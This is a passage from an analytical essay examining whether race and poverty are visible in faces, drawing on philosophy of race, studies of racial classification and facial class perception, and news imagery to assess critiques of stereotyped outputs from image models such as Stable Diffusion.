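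Besides protecting people, consent gives them a say in how they are shown. When a charity asks a woman for permission to photograph her, she can refuse, insist on wearing her good dress, or agree only if the charity mentions her landlord. If the charity generates the picture, there is no woman to ask, and it can show hardship without listening to anyone who has lived through it. Alenichev and colleagues want more money to go to local photojournalism instead.

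The public seems to share some of these doubts. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports that YouGov asked 2,097 people in the UK about generated stories or images showing the types of people a charity helps. 69% opposed them and 12% found them acceptable. Opposition fell to 44% for AI-written stories based on the experiences of real people the charity had helped, provided that someone checked them. Only the first question included images, but the comparison suggests that part of the objection is to invented people rather than to AI itself.

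Bond, the British network of development charities, summarises the East Anglia study in *Artificial authenticity* (2026) and recommends a compromise. Charities that use generated pictures should avoid imitating photographs and should let the communities they depict help write the prompts and approve the results. Community members know what their houses, clothes and work look like, so their prompts could specify details that the model would otherwise fill in. They would also be very unlikely to ask for "a poor person", because people describing their own village have more to mention than their poverty.

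## Whether race can be seen

Bianchi and colleagues discuss race and class together when they explain why nobody should ask for "the face of a poor person". The claim that a face can't show someone's class is easy to accept. Race is a harder case, because most people who try to explain it soon mention skin colour. Race may be like a judge's status, which is socially constructed but still visible in court.

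### A bundle that includes skin colour

Their source for saying that race is not immutable is the article by Sen and Wasow, two political scientists who were trying to solve a problem in statistics. Many statisticians accept the rule "No causation without manipulation", which Paul Holland stated in 1986. Under this rule, something counts as a cause only if a researcher could in principle change it and leave everything else alone. A researcher cannot randomly assign race to job applicants the way a doctor can randomly give a drug to half of her patients.

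Wasow's lecture slides on the article add two more difficulties. Race can affect nearly everything that happens to a person after birth, so a researcher who compares Black and white applicants with equal schooling may already have removed part of the effect of race. Race is also unstable, because racial categories vary by time and place.

Sen and Wasow propose treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of separate elements such as skin colour, language, neighbourhood and socioeconomic status. A researcher can't change the whole bundle but can often study one stick. One way is to show people a racial cue and measure how they react. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a famous experiment of this kind. Researchers sent employers invented résumés with randomly chosen names, and those with white-sounding names received 50%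 more callbacks. The other way is to compare people within one racial group who differ in a single element, such as skin tone.

The article supports the claim that race is not fixed, but not the claim that race can't be seen, since one of the sticks is skin colour. Researchers could replace the names on the résumés with photographs, and the experiment would work only because employers can learn something about an applicant's race by looking.

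The bundle may explain why inferring "not visible" from "changeable" seemed natural. The elements people can change most easily include their neighbourhood and wealth, which a close-up of a face doesn't show, while skin colour is harder to change and easier to see.

Viewing race as a bundle of elements also suggests a better reason for bringing it into an argument about poverty. If socioeconomic status is one of those elements, a model prompted for "a poor person" may add several of the others to the picture. That would describe what Stable Diffusion did in 2022. But this is an objection to the model's inference from one element to another, and an illustrator could draw a poor person without making that inference.

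Other writers on discrimination disagree about whether the sticks are parts of race or only signs of it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that a name on a résumé is a signal, which matters because the employer infers something about the applicant's race from it. He adds that race can be socially constructed and still be more than its signals. Mossé and colleagues treat race as a broad description of many narrower facts, as "red" is a broad description of crimson and scarlet. A painter who wants something red can choose any shade of red, but some of the facts behind race concern wealth, education or social norms, which are not themselves visible.

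### Quace

In *But What Are You Really?*, the philosopher Charles Mills imagined a country that gives every citizen a random code at birth, Q1, Q2 or Q3, called their "quace", and prints it on passports and driving licences. Children need not have their parents' code, and no code is linked to a particular appearance or to any advantage. Quace is socially constructed and invisible, so an illustrator asked to draw "the face of a Q2" could draw anyone.

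That request would be harmless, at least at first, because nobody in the country thinks better or worse of a Q2. But if an image model always responded with pictures of red-haired men, people might start to assume that red-haired men were Q2s, even though quace had no particular look before.

Race differs from quace because societies attach it to bodies and families. In what Mills calls a vertical racial system, they also rank the races and give some of them power over others. He thought the United States and many other countries had been such systems. On his view, skin colour, hair and other features vary continuously, with no natural boundaries between races. Societies decide where one race ends and another begins, but anyone can see the features themselves.

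Sociologists who think race is constructed often include looks in their definitions. Desmond and Emirbayer (2009), in *What is Racial Domination*, base race on "phenotype or ancestry", where phenotype means physical appearance, including skin tone and hair texture. Sally Haslanger also includes looks in *Gender and Race* (2000), which asks what concept of race would be most useful for fighting injustice and doesn't claim to report what people ordinarily mean by the word. On her definition, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) reproduces for students, a group is racialized if its members hold a privileged or subordinate position in society, if "observed or imagined bodily features" mark them out for it, and if people take those features as evidence of ancestors from a certain part of the world.

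A portrait of "a Black person" can therefore show the marks in Haslanger's definition, such as dark skin and tightly curled hair, but not the position, because a face doesn't reveal how landlords or the police treat the person. Since the definition also includes "imagined" marks, a society could racialize people who look like everyone else if enough people believed they had the marks, and a picture could then show only what people believed.

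Poverty is also a social position, but the meaning of "poor" includes no bodily mark. Haslanger's definition still suggests a danger in drawing "a poor person". If people came to believe that the poor had a distinctive look inherited from ancestors in a particular region, the poor would meet her definition of a racialized group. A model that keeps giving poor people dark faces encourages something close to that belief.

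### Visible by definition, or an illusion

The philosopher Michael Hardimon goes further than Haslanger and makes actual visible difference part of the concept of race. In *Rethinking Race* (2017) he describes a minimal idea of race, without any claims about intelligence or character. A race here is a group of people who differ from other groups in a pattern of visible physical features, share a line of ancestry, and have ancestors from a distinct geographical area. Hardimon thinks such groups exist. He uses another word, "socialrace", for the social positions that interest Haslanger.

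If Hardimon is right, the claim that race is "uncorrelated with visual attributes" is false, because a group without a visible pattern would not be a race. An illustrator can draw "a Black person" using features from that pattern, without assuming anything about the person's wealth or morals. But the pattern belongs to the group, so the definition allows for members who don't fit it, and no single portrait can show how the whole group looks. An illustrator has no such pattern for "a poor person", because people don't become poor by sharing features or ancestors.

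Glasgow (2009), in *A Theory of Race*, concludes that race, as people ordinarily conceive it, is an illusion. He argues that people who use racial terms are ordinarily trying to refer to biological groups, but that no biological groups fit those terms. He has in mind the historical concept of race, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, divided humanity into a few separate groups, each with its own inherited biological foundation.

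Something can be easy to draw even if it is an illusion. Glasgow mentions witches as a kind that people once talked about but that turned out not to exist. Children can still recognise a picture of a witch by her hat and broomstick. Similarly, a portrait of "a Black person" would show real skin and hair, and the mistake would lie in the viewer's belief that they mark a natural kind. Glasgow wants people to keep words like "Black" but use them only for social groups. If they did, drawing a Black person might be more like drawing a journalist, whom viewers recognise from cues in the picture.

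His doubts don't apply to poverty, because few people think that "poor" names a biological group. A biologist who looked for such a group and found none would not have shown that poverty is an illusion. The philosophers' reasons for doubting that race is natural are therefore not reasons to doubt that class can be seen.

### When looks and ancestry conflict

Appearance is only one of seven criteria that Mills thinks people use to decide someone's race. The others are ancestry, the person's own knowledge of that ancestry, other people's knowledge of it, culture, experience and self-identification. These criteria usually indicate the same race, but Mills made up ten cases in which they don't.

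Mills described a man he called Mr Oreo, who has dark skin and known Black ancestry but writes "white" on official forms and rejects Black culture. Mills denied that people can change their race by individual decision, because society sets the rules. The opposite case is a pale man with one distant Black ancestor. Under the American "one-drop" rule, by which any Black ancestry makes a person Black, he is Black however he looks. Mills pointed out that this rule is almost unique to the United States, and that many people whom Americans call Black would count as brown or even white in Latin America and the Caribbean.

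Readers disagree about such cases. Velasco (2020), in *Reading questions #15*, asks philosophy students to fill in a chart with the race of each of Mills's ten people. He offers two sample answers for the first person: that the man is really white because his skin is so light, and that he is really Black because he says he is.

A picture can't include most of what the students are considering. Viewers of "Migrant Mother" had only a face, some clothes and a caption, and most mistook Thompson for a white woman. An image model has the same limits when someone asks for "a Black person". It will probably draw someone most viewers would call Black, which leaves out Black people whom strangers take for white. How much a viewer can learn from skin colour also varies by country. Sen and Wasow note in their slides that in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more of the differences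 in wealth and income than racial categories do, while in Guatemala the categories explain more.

### The same face in two sets of clothes

*Looking the Part* (Freeman, Penner and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people judge race by clothes as well as by skin and features. The researchers altered 16 computer-generated faces in small steps to make 13 versions of each, from the most typically white to the most typically Black, and added either business clothes or a janitor's clothes. They asked 34 students to press one key for "White" or another for "Black" as quickly and accurately as they could.

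The students were more likely to choose "Black" when the person pictured wore a janitor's clothes, but the effect was small. By the researchers' figures, swapping business clothes for a janitor's changed the answers about as much as moving a sixth of a step along the scale of faces. The students called the most ambiguous faces Black between 60% and 70% of the time. For a face they would call Black 65% of the time, an effect of this size means about 63% in business clothes and 67% in a janitor's. The clothes mattered more for ambiguous faces than for clear ones.

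In a second experiment, 21 students chose a face's race by moving a mouse to a button in one of the top corners of the screen. When they chose the race that did not match the clothes, such as "White" for a face in a janitor's outfit, the mouse's path tended to bend slightly towards the other button. Freeman and colleagues think the clothes brought a stereotype to mind while the students were still making out the face. But the path can also bend because a student is unsure which answer to give, so it doesn't prove that the clothes changed how the face looked to them.

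Both experiments forced a choice between two races, and most of the students were white Americans. But the clothes were assigned at random, so the results are still good evidence that signs of status can influence judgements of race. An illustrator who shows poverty by dressing a racially ambiguous figure in a worn-out coat may therefore lead a few more viewers to see a Black person, even if the skin colour stays the same. The effect is much too small to explain the dark faces in Stable Diffusion's images.

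### Losing a job and changing race

Two members of the same team, Andrew Penner and Aliya Saperstein, had already looked for this influence outside the laboratory. In 2008 they published an analysis of an American survey that had questioned the same people repeatedly since 1979. Interviewers recorded each person's race as white, black or other. National Geographic's *Social status shapes racial identity* reports that the recorded race of about one in five people changed at least once over 19 years. People recorded as white were less likely to be recorded as white the next time if they had since lost their job, gone to prison or fallen into poverty.

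Mistakes in recording could explain some of the changes. Penner and Saperstein checked this using recorded gender, which changed from one year to the next in only 0.27% of cases. That rate is for pairs of records, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of one in five people. Over 17 rounds of interviews, changes at that rate would affect roughly 4% of people, still far below 20%.

Some researchers doubted the explanation from the start. "It's not social status that shapes race, it's race that shapes social status," Robert Carter, a psychologist at Columbia, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Racial stereotypes and social status*. Saperstein and Penner think both happen. In their 2012 paper, *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, they argued that such changes in race help keep inequality in place, because people who lose status tend to move out of the privileged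 racial category.

Four years later, two groups of critics replied. Richard Alba and colleagues argued that the changes were rarer than the 2012 article implied and mostly involved people who were Hispanic or of mixed race. They found "very little fluidity" among other Black and white Americans, the Russell Sage Foundation reports in *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology*. The survey's options may have contributed to this pattern, since interviewers had to classify Mexican Americans as white, black or other.

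The second group, Kramer, DeFina and Hannon, argued that random mistakes could produce the whole pattern. Gullickson explains how in *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*. Suppose nobody's race ever changes, but a clerk ticks the wrong box for one person in a hundred. Some people recorded as white and later as Black will be Black people whose first record was wrong. Black Americans have a higher unemployment rate, so unemployment will be higher in this group than among people recorded as white both times. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that unemployment had changed how interviewers saw people.

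In *Still Searching for a True Race?* (2016), Saperstein and Penner answered that their critics had put mistakes into only one of the two records in their simulation. When they put mistakes into both, the false effects on how people described their own race fell by about half. The results for interviewers are more relevant to pictures because they concern how people look to others. The table converts those results into changes in the odds that an interviewer recorded someone as Black or as white. The "mistakes only" columns average 1,000 simulations in which every difference between records was a random mistake.

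| Person's situation | Recorded as Black: survey | Recorded as Black: mistakes only | Recorded as white: survey | Recorded as white: mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | +38% | +39% | −25% | −23% |
| In poverty | +42% | +43% | −31% | −27% |
| Had been in prison | +38% | +35% | −28% | −24% |
| Received welfare | +20% | +12% | −11% | −10% |

Mistakes alone can explain nearly all of the apparent effect on being seen as Black, except perhaps for welfare. The effects of unemployment and poverty on being seen as white were larger than in about 98% or more of the simulations, but only by a few percentage points. The simulation favors the critics' case because it treats every change as a mistake. Saperstein and Penner also got similar results after removing cases where a person's recorded race changed for a single interview and then changed back. Still, the survey supports a much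 smaller effect than the original figures suggest.

Gullickson's simulation showed that researchers can avoid the bias by comparing each person only with their own earlier and later records. Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, did this for people interviewed in jail or prison. Of the 620 people in the survey who had ever been behind bars, 61 were recorded as "white" in a smaller share of their interviews there than of their interviews before they were first locked up, and another 61 in a larger share. Saperstein and Penner replied that they had found effects with the same method in other data, including a link between arrest and later classification as Black. They described the clothing experiment as their strongest evidence about causes.

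A more recent historical study, *The Social and Statistical Construction of Race* (Adukia, Hornbeck and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of the dispute by comparing people with the same skin tone. It used Freedman's Bank records, which noted customers' skin tones between 1865 and 1874, and looked at the same people in the 1870 census. Among those with light brown skin, the richer and the literate were more likely to be recorded as white or "Mulatto". Wealth could therefore affect how people near a boundary between categories were classified. Gullickson reports a remark by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who is not near such a boundary, that no number of jail terms would get him counted as Black.

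Stereotypes can even affect official records of the dead. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* reports that certificates were more likely to record homicide victims as Black than similar people who had died in other ways. Whoever filled in the certificate knew how the person had died, and the survey interviewers had often heard about the lost job. Someone who types "a poor person" likewise knows the description before seeing the picture. The word "poor" may slightly affect what race they see in the face, as well as what face the model draws.

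### Learning race without seeing it

Osagie Obasogie, a law professor, asked whether people need to see in order to think of race as visible. For *Blinded by Sight* (2014), he interviewed more than 100 people who had been blind since birth. They mostly defined race as sighted people do, by skin colour and facial features rather than by voice or accent. They had learned from family, friends and institutions which bodily differences mattered and how to treat people who had them.

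Obasogie concluded that sighted people also learn which differences to notice, so race is not simply obvious to the eye. They rarely realise this because, once learned, the differences seem to stand out by themselves. Ear shape, for example, is as visible as skin colour, but hardly anyone could describe their colleagues' ears. Obasogie's conclusion fits Mills's view that societies choose where to draw the lines between races.

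The people interviewed had learned the importance of skin colour from others. Society produces that importance, but not the colour itself. The interviews don't show that skin colour is invisible or imaginary, since people who are blind from birth also learn that snow is white, and nobody infers that society made it white. Someone who has learned the importance of skin colour can go on to recognise many people's race by looking, much as a birdwatcher who has learned the markings can recognise a finch.

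### Which version of the premise survives

Bianchi and colleagues need a premise about what looks can settle. For race, the best available premise is the modest one that a person's appearance does not by itself determine what race they are. Mills's cases and the evidence from the boundaries between categories support it. This premise is a good reason to distrust software that assigns a race to passers-by, but a poor reason to refuse a request for a picture. A textbook publisher who wants an illustration of Black voters registering in Alabama in 1965 needs people whom readers will recognise as Black, and an artist can provide them without implying that every Black person looks like that. Rose (2023), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, asks economists to measure how observers perceive a person's racial identity, and not to rely only on the race recorded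 in the data. For most requests, perceived race is all the user wants a picture to convey.

The premise can be stronger for poverty. Looks count for something in a dispute about someone's race, even if ancestry or upbringing may outweigh them, but they count for nothing in a dispute about whether someone is poor once their finances are known. If a gaunt woman in a torn coat turns out to own three hotels, nobody argues that she is poor because of how she looks. This would be equally true if poverty lasted for life.

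That gives the argument a sounder second step than the one Bianchi and colleagues offered, and it doesn't mention race. But it doesn't rule out a face being evidence of poverty. Similarly, a tan doesn't make someone a holidaymaker, but in Glasgow in January it is fair evidence that they have been on holiday.

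## Whether poverty shows in a face

Psychologists have asked people to sort photographs of strangers into rich and poor, and people do slightly better than they would by guessing. If Bianchi and colleagues meant that class has no correlation with looks, they seem to be wrong. But the correlation is so small that a face is weak evidence of whether any one person is poor, and the correlation is an even worse guide to drawing a poor person.

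### What counts as class

Class can mean how much someone earns, how much they own or what job they do, and people often rank high on one of these and low on another. A retired docker, for example, may have a small pension but own a valuable house. *The Visibility of Social Class From Facial Cues* (Bjornsdottir and Rule, 2017) defines class as a person's income, education and occupational prestige, together with their own sense of where they rank. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu also counted the tastes and bearing that people acquire as they grow up, such as how they stand, speak and dress.

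Class in Bourdieu's sense is the kind most likely to show in a photograph, because it includes haircuts and posture. It also tends to persist when a person's finances change. A barrister who goes bankrupt may be poor but still look and sound like a barrister, and a poor person who wins the lottery still has the same face. "A poor person" is a phrase about money, so it describes the bankrupt barrister but not the lottery winner.

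Income is only a moderate guide to class in the broader sense. In *Consistent Facial Cues to Social Class Across Two Different Western Contexts*, Bjornsdottir, Morgan and colleagues (2025) asked Canadian students for their family income, their parents' education, the class they thought they belonged to and their place on a ten-rung social ladder. Statistically, the four answers were consistent with a single underlying factor. The students' choice of class matched this factor closely (0.91, where 1 is a perfect match), while family income matched it much less closely (0.52).

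Bjornsdottir and Rule point out that class is fairly stable over a lifetime, contrary to what most people believe. This is a reason to expect it to have some visible effect, because thirty years of night shifts and no dental care can change a face in ways that one bad month can't.

### Sorting rich faces from poor ones

For their main test, Bjornsdottir and Rule took 160 photographs of white people aged 18 to 35 from American dating advertisements. Half reported incomes above $150,000 and half below $35,000. The researchers left out anyone with glasses, piercings or facial hair, then removed the colour and background and cropped each picture to the hair, ears and chin. They asked 81 Canadian students to label each face rich or poor on first impression, and repeated the test with 80 American online workers.

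People choose their own pictures for dating sites, so the researchers also used 160 laboratory photographs of Canadian students, half of them white and half East Asian, with neutral expressions. Here "rich" meant a family income above $100,000 and "poor" meant one below $60,000. Another test used photographs of the same students smiling.

Bjornsdottir and Rule scored the viewers with a statistic called A′, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The last column converts A′ to the share of correct answers with the formula 1 ÷ (3 − 2A′), which assumes that a viewer judges both groups equally well.

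| Photographs | A′ | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dating photographs, judged by students | 0.61 | 56% |
| Dating photographs, judged by online workers | 0.64 | 58% |
| Dating photographs, mouth only | 0.58 | 54% |
| Dating photographs, eyes only | 0.52 | 51% |
| Laboratory photographs, neutral | 0.52 | 51% |
| Laboratory photographs, smiling | 0.50 | 50% |

All but the last result are statistically better than chance because many people judged many faces, but that doesn't make the effect large. People looking at the neutral laboratory photographs got about one more face right in every hundred than they would have by guessing at random.

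These figures are hard to apply to poverty. Neither set included people with middling incomes, which made the sorting easier than it would be on a street. Many of the people classed as "poor" may not have been poor. In 2013, when the researchers collected the dating photographs, an income of $34,000 was well over twice the official American poverty line for someone living alone. The daters also reported their own incomes. Someone who exaggerates their salary may also choose a flattering photograph, which could produce part of the result even if rich and poor people looked the same.

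In 2025 Bjornsdottir and colleagues showed viewers neutral photographs of 493 students from across the whole range of class. Viewers' judgements were related to the students' actual class, but the standardised coefficient was only 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This means the two shared less than 2% of their variation. The researchers also used 330 portraits of people who had graduated from an Icelandic school between 1945 and 1964, with their parents' occupations as the measure of class. Neither North American nor Icelandic viewers judged class from these portraits accurately enough to rule out chance, although the Icelanders came close. But separate raters in both places found people from higher-class families somewhat more attractive and more positive-looking.

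### Why a richer face might look happier

Raters also found the richer people in the 2017 dating photographs more attractive, healthy and intelligent-looking. Those differences did not appear in the laboratory photographs, where mood was the only cue Bjornsdottir and Rule could confirm. Raters saw each neutral face for half a second and scored its mood from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). The richer students averaged 3.44 and the poorer ones 3.19, so both groups looked slightly unhappy. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen richer student would look happier than a randomly chosen poorer one about 61% of the time.

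Bjornsdottir and Rule suggest that people's habitual expressions gradually shape their faces. Frequent smiling, for example, develops certain muscles and creases that remain visible when the face is at rest. If hardship makes people unhappy more often, their resting faces may come to show it. The researchers call this speculation. It is a bold explanation for students with an average age of 19, because the earlier evidence came from women whose expressions had had a lifetime to shape their faces. More simply, students who were worried about money may have looked a little less cheerful on the day.

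News coverage made the cue sound much stronger. CNN (2017) reported that even the subtlest signs of positivity were "strong indicators" of higher class and that the eyes were a strong indicator of income, but viewers who saw only the eyes were right about 51% of the time.

### What viewers rely on

People rely on looks to judge wealth far more than the facts justify. In the dating photographs, the attractiveness of a face had a correlation of 0.36 with whether the person was actually rich, but 0.80 with how often viewers called the person rich. In the laboratory photographs, viewers called students rich 37% of the time when their expressions were neutral and 55% of the time when they smiled, regardless of family income.

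These impressions can affect other judgements. Bjornsdottir and Rule told 75 people that the students had recently graduated in accounting, and asked how likely each was to get a job as an accountant. On a scale from 1 to 8, the richer students averaged 5.37 and the poorer ones 4.47. But the researchers used only the 40 faces that earlier viewers had sorted most accurately, so the result shows only that looking rich is an advantage.

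Race and sex affect the judgements too. Bjornsdottir and Beacon (2024), in *Stereotypes Bias Social Class Perception from Faces*, showed British viewers 240 neutral photographs. The viewers judged Black faces to be lower in class than white or Asian ones, and women's faces lower than men's. The researchers had chosen photographs that earlier raters found equally attractive and happy across the races, so neither cue explains the lower ratings of Black faces. In further experiments, changing a face's expression or giving its skin a healthier tint also shifted the judgement.

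In *Social Class Perception Is Driven by Stereotype-Related Facial Features* (2024), Bjornsdottir, Hensel and colleagues asked 30 young white British people to rate 2,400 computer-generated white faces from richest to poorest. The faces did not belong to real people, so no rating could be right or wrong. The features that made a face look poor, such as a downturned mouth and darker skin, overlapped with those that made faces look incompetent, cold or untrustworthy to another group. In PsyPost's *New study pinpoints specific facial features linked to perceptions of social class*, Bjornsdottir stresses that the findings do not show what people of different classes actually look like.

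Clothes can also change what viewers think they see in a face. Researchers at Princeton paired photographs of men's faces with clothes that looked slightly richer or slightly poorer. The differences were so small that when other people described the clothes, only one of their 4,725 words was "rich", "poor" or a synonym. Viewers still rated the same face as more competent with the richer clothes, even when they saw it for only about an eighth of a second. The effect persisted when the researchers told viewers that all the men earned around $80,000, and when they asked viewers to ignore the clothes and offered $100 for the most accurate ratings. The researchers used only men's faces because people judge men's and women's competence in systematically different ways (Princeton SPIA, 2019).

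These experiments measured judgments of competence, not class, but they matter for portraits of poor people because a close-up often includes a collar. A viewer who thinks a man has the face of someone who would struggle in life may be reacting to his shirt. Bjornsdottir and Rule avoided this problem by cropping their photographs at the chin.

### If one person in ten is poor

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 adults in a town are poor, and that someone judging their faces is right about 60% of the poor people and 60% of everyone else. That is slightly better than any group of viewers did in Bjornsdottir and Rule's tests. The judge correctly labels 60 of the 100 poor people as poor, but also gives that label to 360 (40%) of the other 900. Only 60 of the 420 people labelled poor, or about 14%, are poor.

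Any adult in the town has a 10% chance of being poor, and the chance rises to 14% if the judge thinks their face looks poor. The judge is right about 600 people, but would be right about 900 by calling nobody poor. To be right more often than wrong when calling someone poor, the judge would need to be more than 90% accurate about both groups. In a town where half the adults were poor, the same judge would be right about 60% of the people labelled poor, but mainly because so many people there were poor.

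Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If a clue leads to 60% of poor people being labelled poor, and 40% of everyone else, then that label multiplies the odds that someone is poor by 1.5. If one person in ten is poor, it takes six independent clues of that strength to make poverty more likely than not. A wide photograph of someone's home could easily contain six, and an earth floor is a much stronger clue than any of these. A close-up of a face contains fewer, and they are unlikely to be independent, since the mouth and the eyes may both reflect the same mood.

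### A slight difference and a recognisable look

A feature can be more common in a group without identifying its members the way a robe identifies a judge. Left-handedness is slightly more common among men than among women, but drawing a figure with a pencil in the left hand wouldn't show that the figure is a man.

In the laboratory photographs, poorer people looked only slightly less cheerful on average. If a model reproduced that difference faithfully, its hundred faces for "a poor person" would look almost exactly like its hundred faces for "a person". No single picture could show the difference, because any face it showed would also be common among people who aren't poor. A generated face that viewers recognise as poor without reading the prompt has to exaggerate the difference, presenting poverty as a look that identifies poor people.

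Bjornsdottir and Rule's blended portraits show how selecting faces can produce this exaggeration. When they averaged the neutral faces of all the rich students and, separately, all the poor students, raters put the two sets 0.37 points apart on a mood scale from −3 to 3. When they averaged only the faces that viewers had sorted most accurately, the gap grew to 1.40 points. Selective captions could lead a model to exaggerate in the same way.

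### The case for drawing a weak correlate

Someone who thinks a weak correlate is enough can reply that illustrators use weak correlates all the time. Picture-book grandmothers have white hair and glasses, although many real grandmothers are in their forties and have neither. Readers understand this as a convention, and it does little harm.

The photographs may also greatly understate how much poverty can mark people. Nearly everyone in them was young, and the North Americans were either advertising for a partner or attending university. Few can have spent decades picking fruit in the sun or living with toothache. Poorer people have worse health and die earlier, and some of that damage is visible. A portrait of an old man with missing teeth may accurately show what poverty did to him, and a rule against such portraits could hide an injustice.

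A face can sometimes show the effects of hardship. This is most relevant to requests that name the hardship, such as "an old man who could never afford a dentist". If the request is for "the face of a poor person", a model will probably generate the marks that viewers expect, which reflect people's stereotypes much more than anyone's income.

If a weak correlate of poverty is enough to justify drawing a downturned mouth, it is also enough to justify the dark faces that Bianchi and colleagues objected to, which defenders of the reply may not want. By the 2022 census figures, knowing that an American was Black raised the odds that they were poor by slightly more than the judge's label did in the imaginary town, even though most Black Americans were not poor.

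Defenders could answer that poverty causes missing teeth but not dark skin. This sensible distinction would allow pictures of real damage without using race as a sign of poverty. But it replaces correlation with a stricter test, whether poverty caused the feature. A downturned mouth would pass that test only if Bjornsdottir and Rule's speculation about habitual expressions is right.

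## What such images do to people who see them

Bianchi and colleagues feared that stereotyped pictures would harden people's ideas about social categories and so encourage discrimination. Experiments partly support this. People who look at a one-sided set of faces often give more stereotyped answers a few minutes later, and the face in a news story about welfare can change what viewers think. But most of these experiments compare one face or set of faces with another. To test the claim that every picture of "a poor person" is harmful, researchers would have to compare even the best set of pictures with no pictures.

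### The face people already imagine

Someone who sees a generated picture of a poor person usually has a picture in mind already. Psychologists can recover a rough version of it with a method called reverse correlation. They lay random visual noise over one copy of a blurred face and the opposite pattern over another, so that wherever one copy is slightly darker, the other is slightly lighter. A participant chooses the copy that better fits a description, and repeats this hundreds of times with new noise. The researchers then average the chosen pictures. Patches that make the face fit the description recur and remain visible, while irrelevant ones mostly cancel out. Averaging 400 choices cuts the irrelevant noise to about a twentieth of its original strength, leaving a rough picture of what the participant was looking for.

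Lei and Bodenhausen (2017), in *Racial Assumptions Color the Mental Representation of Social Class*, used this method with 107 American psychology students. They recruited only students who had scored in the top or bottom third on a survey several weeks earlier, which asked how far they agreed with nine negative statements about poor people. None of the statements mentioned race. Each student then saw 400 pairs of faces, all made from one biracial face, and chose the face in each pair that looked poor, middle-income or rich, depending on the student's group. Lei and Bodenhausen averaged the choices into six composite faces. 84 online workers, who did not know how the faces had been made, rated how stereotypically Black each one looked, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

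| Composite face | Made by students with more contempt for the poor | Made by students with less contempt |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3.11 | 2.83 |
| Middle-income | 1.86 | 2.54 |
| Rich | 1.98 | 2.15 |

Across both groups of students, the poor face scored 2.97 and the middle-income face 2.20, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. People therefore produce the same skew as image models, but a milder one, because even the poor faces scored below the middle of the scale. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) had Stable Diffusion XL generate 10,000 close-up headshots for the word "poor", and their classifier labelled most of them Black.

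The poor faces imagined by the more and less contemptuous students differed by only 0.28 points, which was not statistically significant. The two groups differed more in how they imagined people with middle incomes. However, when the raters had to name each face's race, they called the more contemptuous students' poor face Black more often. "Contempt" is a strong word for that group, whose average answer to the negative statements was close to neutral.

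The poor and rich composites were 2.3 points apart on how well-groomed they looked and 2.0 on friendliness, compared with 0.9 on Blackness. Balancing the races in a model's pictures would not correct the differences in grooming and friendliness.

The main weakness of the experiment is that each composite averages the choices of only about 18 students. Hutchings, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens* that group averages can exaggerate the differences between conditions because they hide disagreement within each group. The ratings from 84 people measure the six pictures precisely, but give much less information about whether another hundred students would produce similar ones.

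Hutchings and colleagues avoided this problem by making a separate image for each of 217 students, who chose faces that looked like either immigrants or American-born citizens. Raters still judged the immigrant faces less trustworthy and less competent, and were more likely to see them as non-white. The students' own feelings about immigrants did not reliably predict how their images looked, so even someone who wishes immigrants well can apparently picture them unflatteringly.

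Another weakness is that participants have to choose a face 400 times, even if they think poor people look like everyone else. Lei and Bodenhausen mention earlier research in which people described "a poor person" in words and did not generally bring up being Black. They suggest that people may be reluctant to say it or unaware that they think it. The question "which face looks poor?" may also make people rely on a stereotype they would not otherwise have used. A model prompted for "the face of a poor person" has to make much the same choice.

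A stereotyped picture can also seem right to the person who asked for it. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, asked 17 people what they expected to see for various prompts before showing them generated pictures. Participants valued diversity, but often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they expected. Interviews with 17 people can't establish how common this is, and the researchers did not measure whether the pictures changed anyone's beliefs.

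### Poor people in the news

Americans may have learned to imagine poor people as Black partly from news photographs. In *Race and Poverty in America*, Gilens (1996) examined every story on poverty in *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News and World Report* from 1988 to 1992. Of the 560 poor people pictured whose race he could identify, 62% were Black, more than twice the real share of Black people among poor Americans. In a sample of 50 television news stories, the figure was 65%.

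The magazines also underrepresented the poor people who get the most public sympathy. Only 2% of those pictured were over 64, compared with 11% of poor Americans, and only 15% of the working-age adults pictured had a job, compared with 51% of poor working-age Americans. All 36 people in the pictures for stories about the "underclass" were Black.

Gilens looked for innocent explanations. Hurried photographers may go to the poorest parts of big cities, where about 61% of poor people were Black. But fewer than one in ten poor Americans lived in such neighbourhoods, and photographers took between 400 and 4,000 pictures for a story, so editors had many to choose from. When he asked the editors what share of the country's poor were Black, their average guess was 42%, which was too high but well below the share in their own magazines.

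Later researchers found similar patterns. Van Doorn studied the same magazines up to 2010 in *Pre- and Post-Welfare Reform Media Portrayals of Poverty in the United States* (2015). The figures from his 474 stories, reported in Hot Air's *To the media, "black" is too often shorthand for "poor"* (2015), also show that Hispanic people appeared in only 13.7% of the images, although they made up 23% of the poor. Dixon covered television, newspapers and websites from 2015 and 2016 in *A Dangerous Distortion of our Families*, written for the campaign group Color Of Change.

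| Period | News outlets | Black share of the poor shown | Black share of the actual poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | Three newsmagazines | 62% | 29% |
| 1992–2010 | The same three newsmagazines | Just over half | About a quarter |
| 2015–2016 | Television, print and online news | 59% | 27% |

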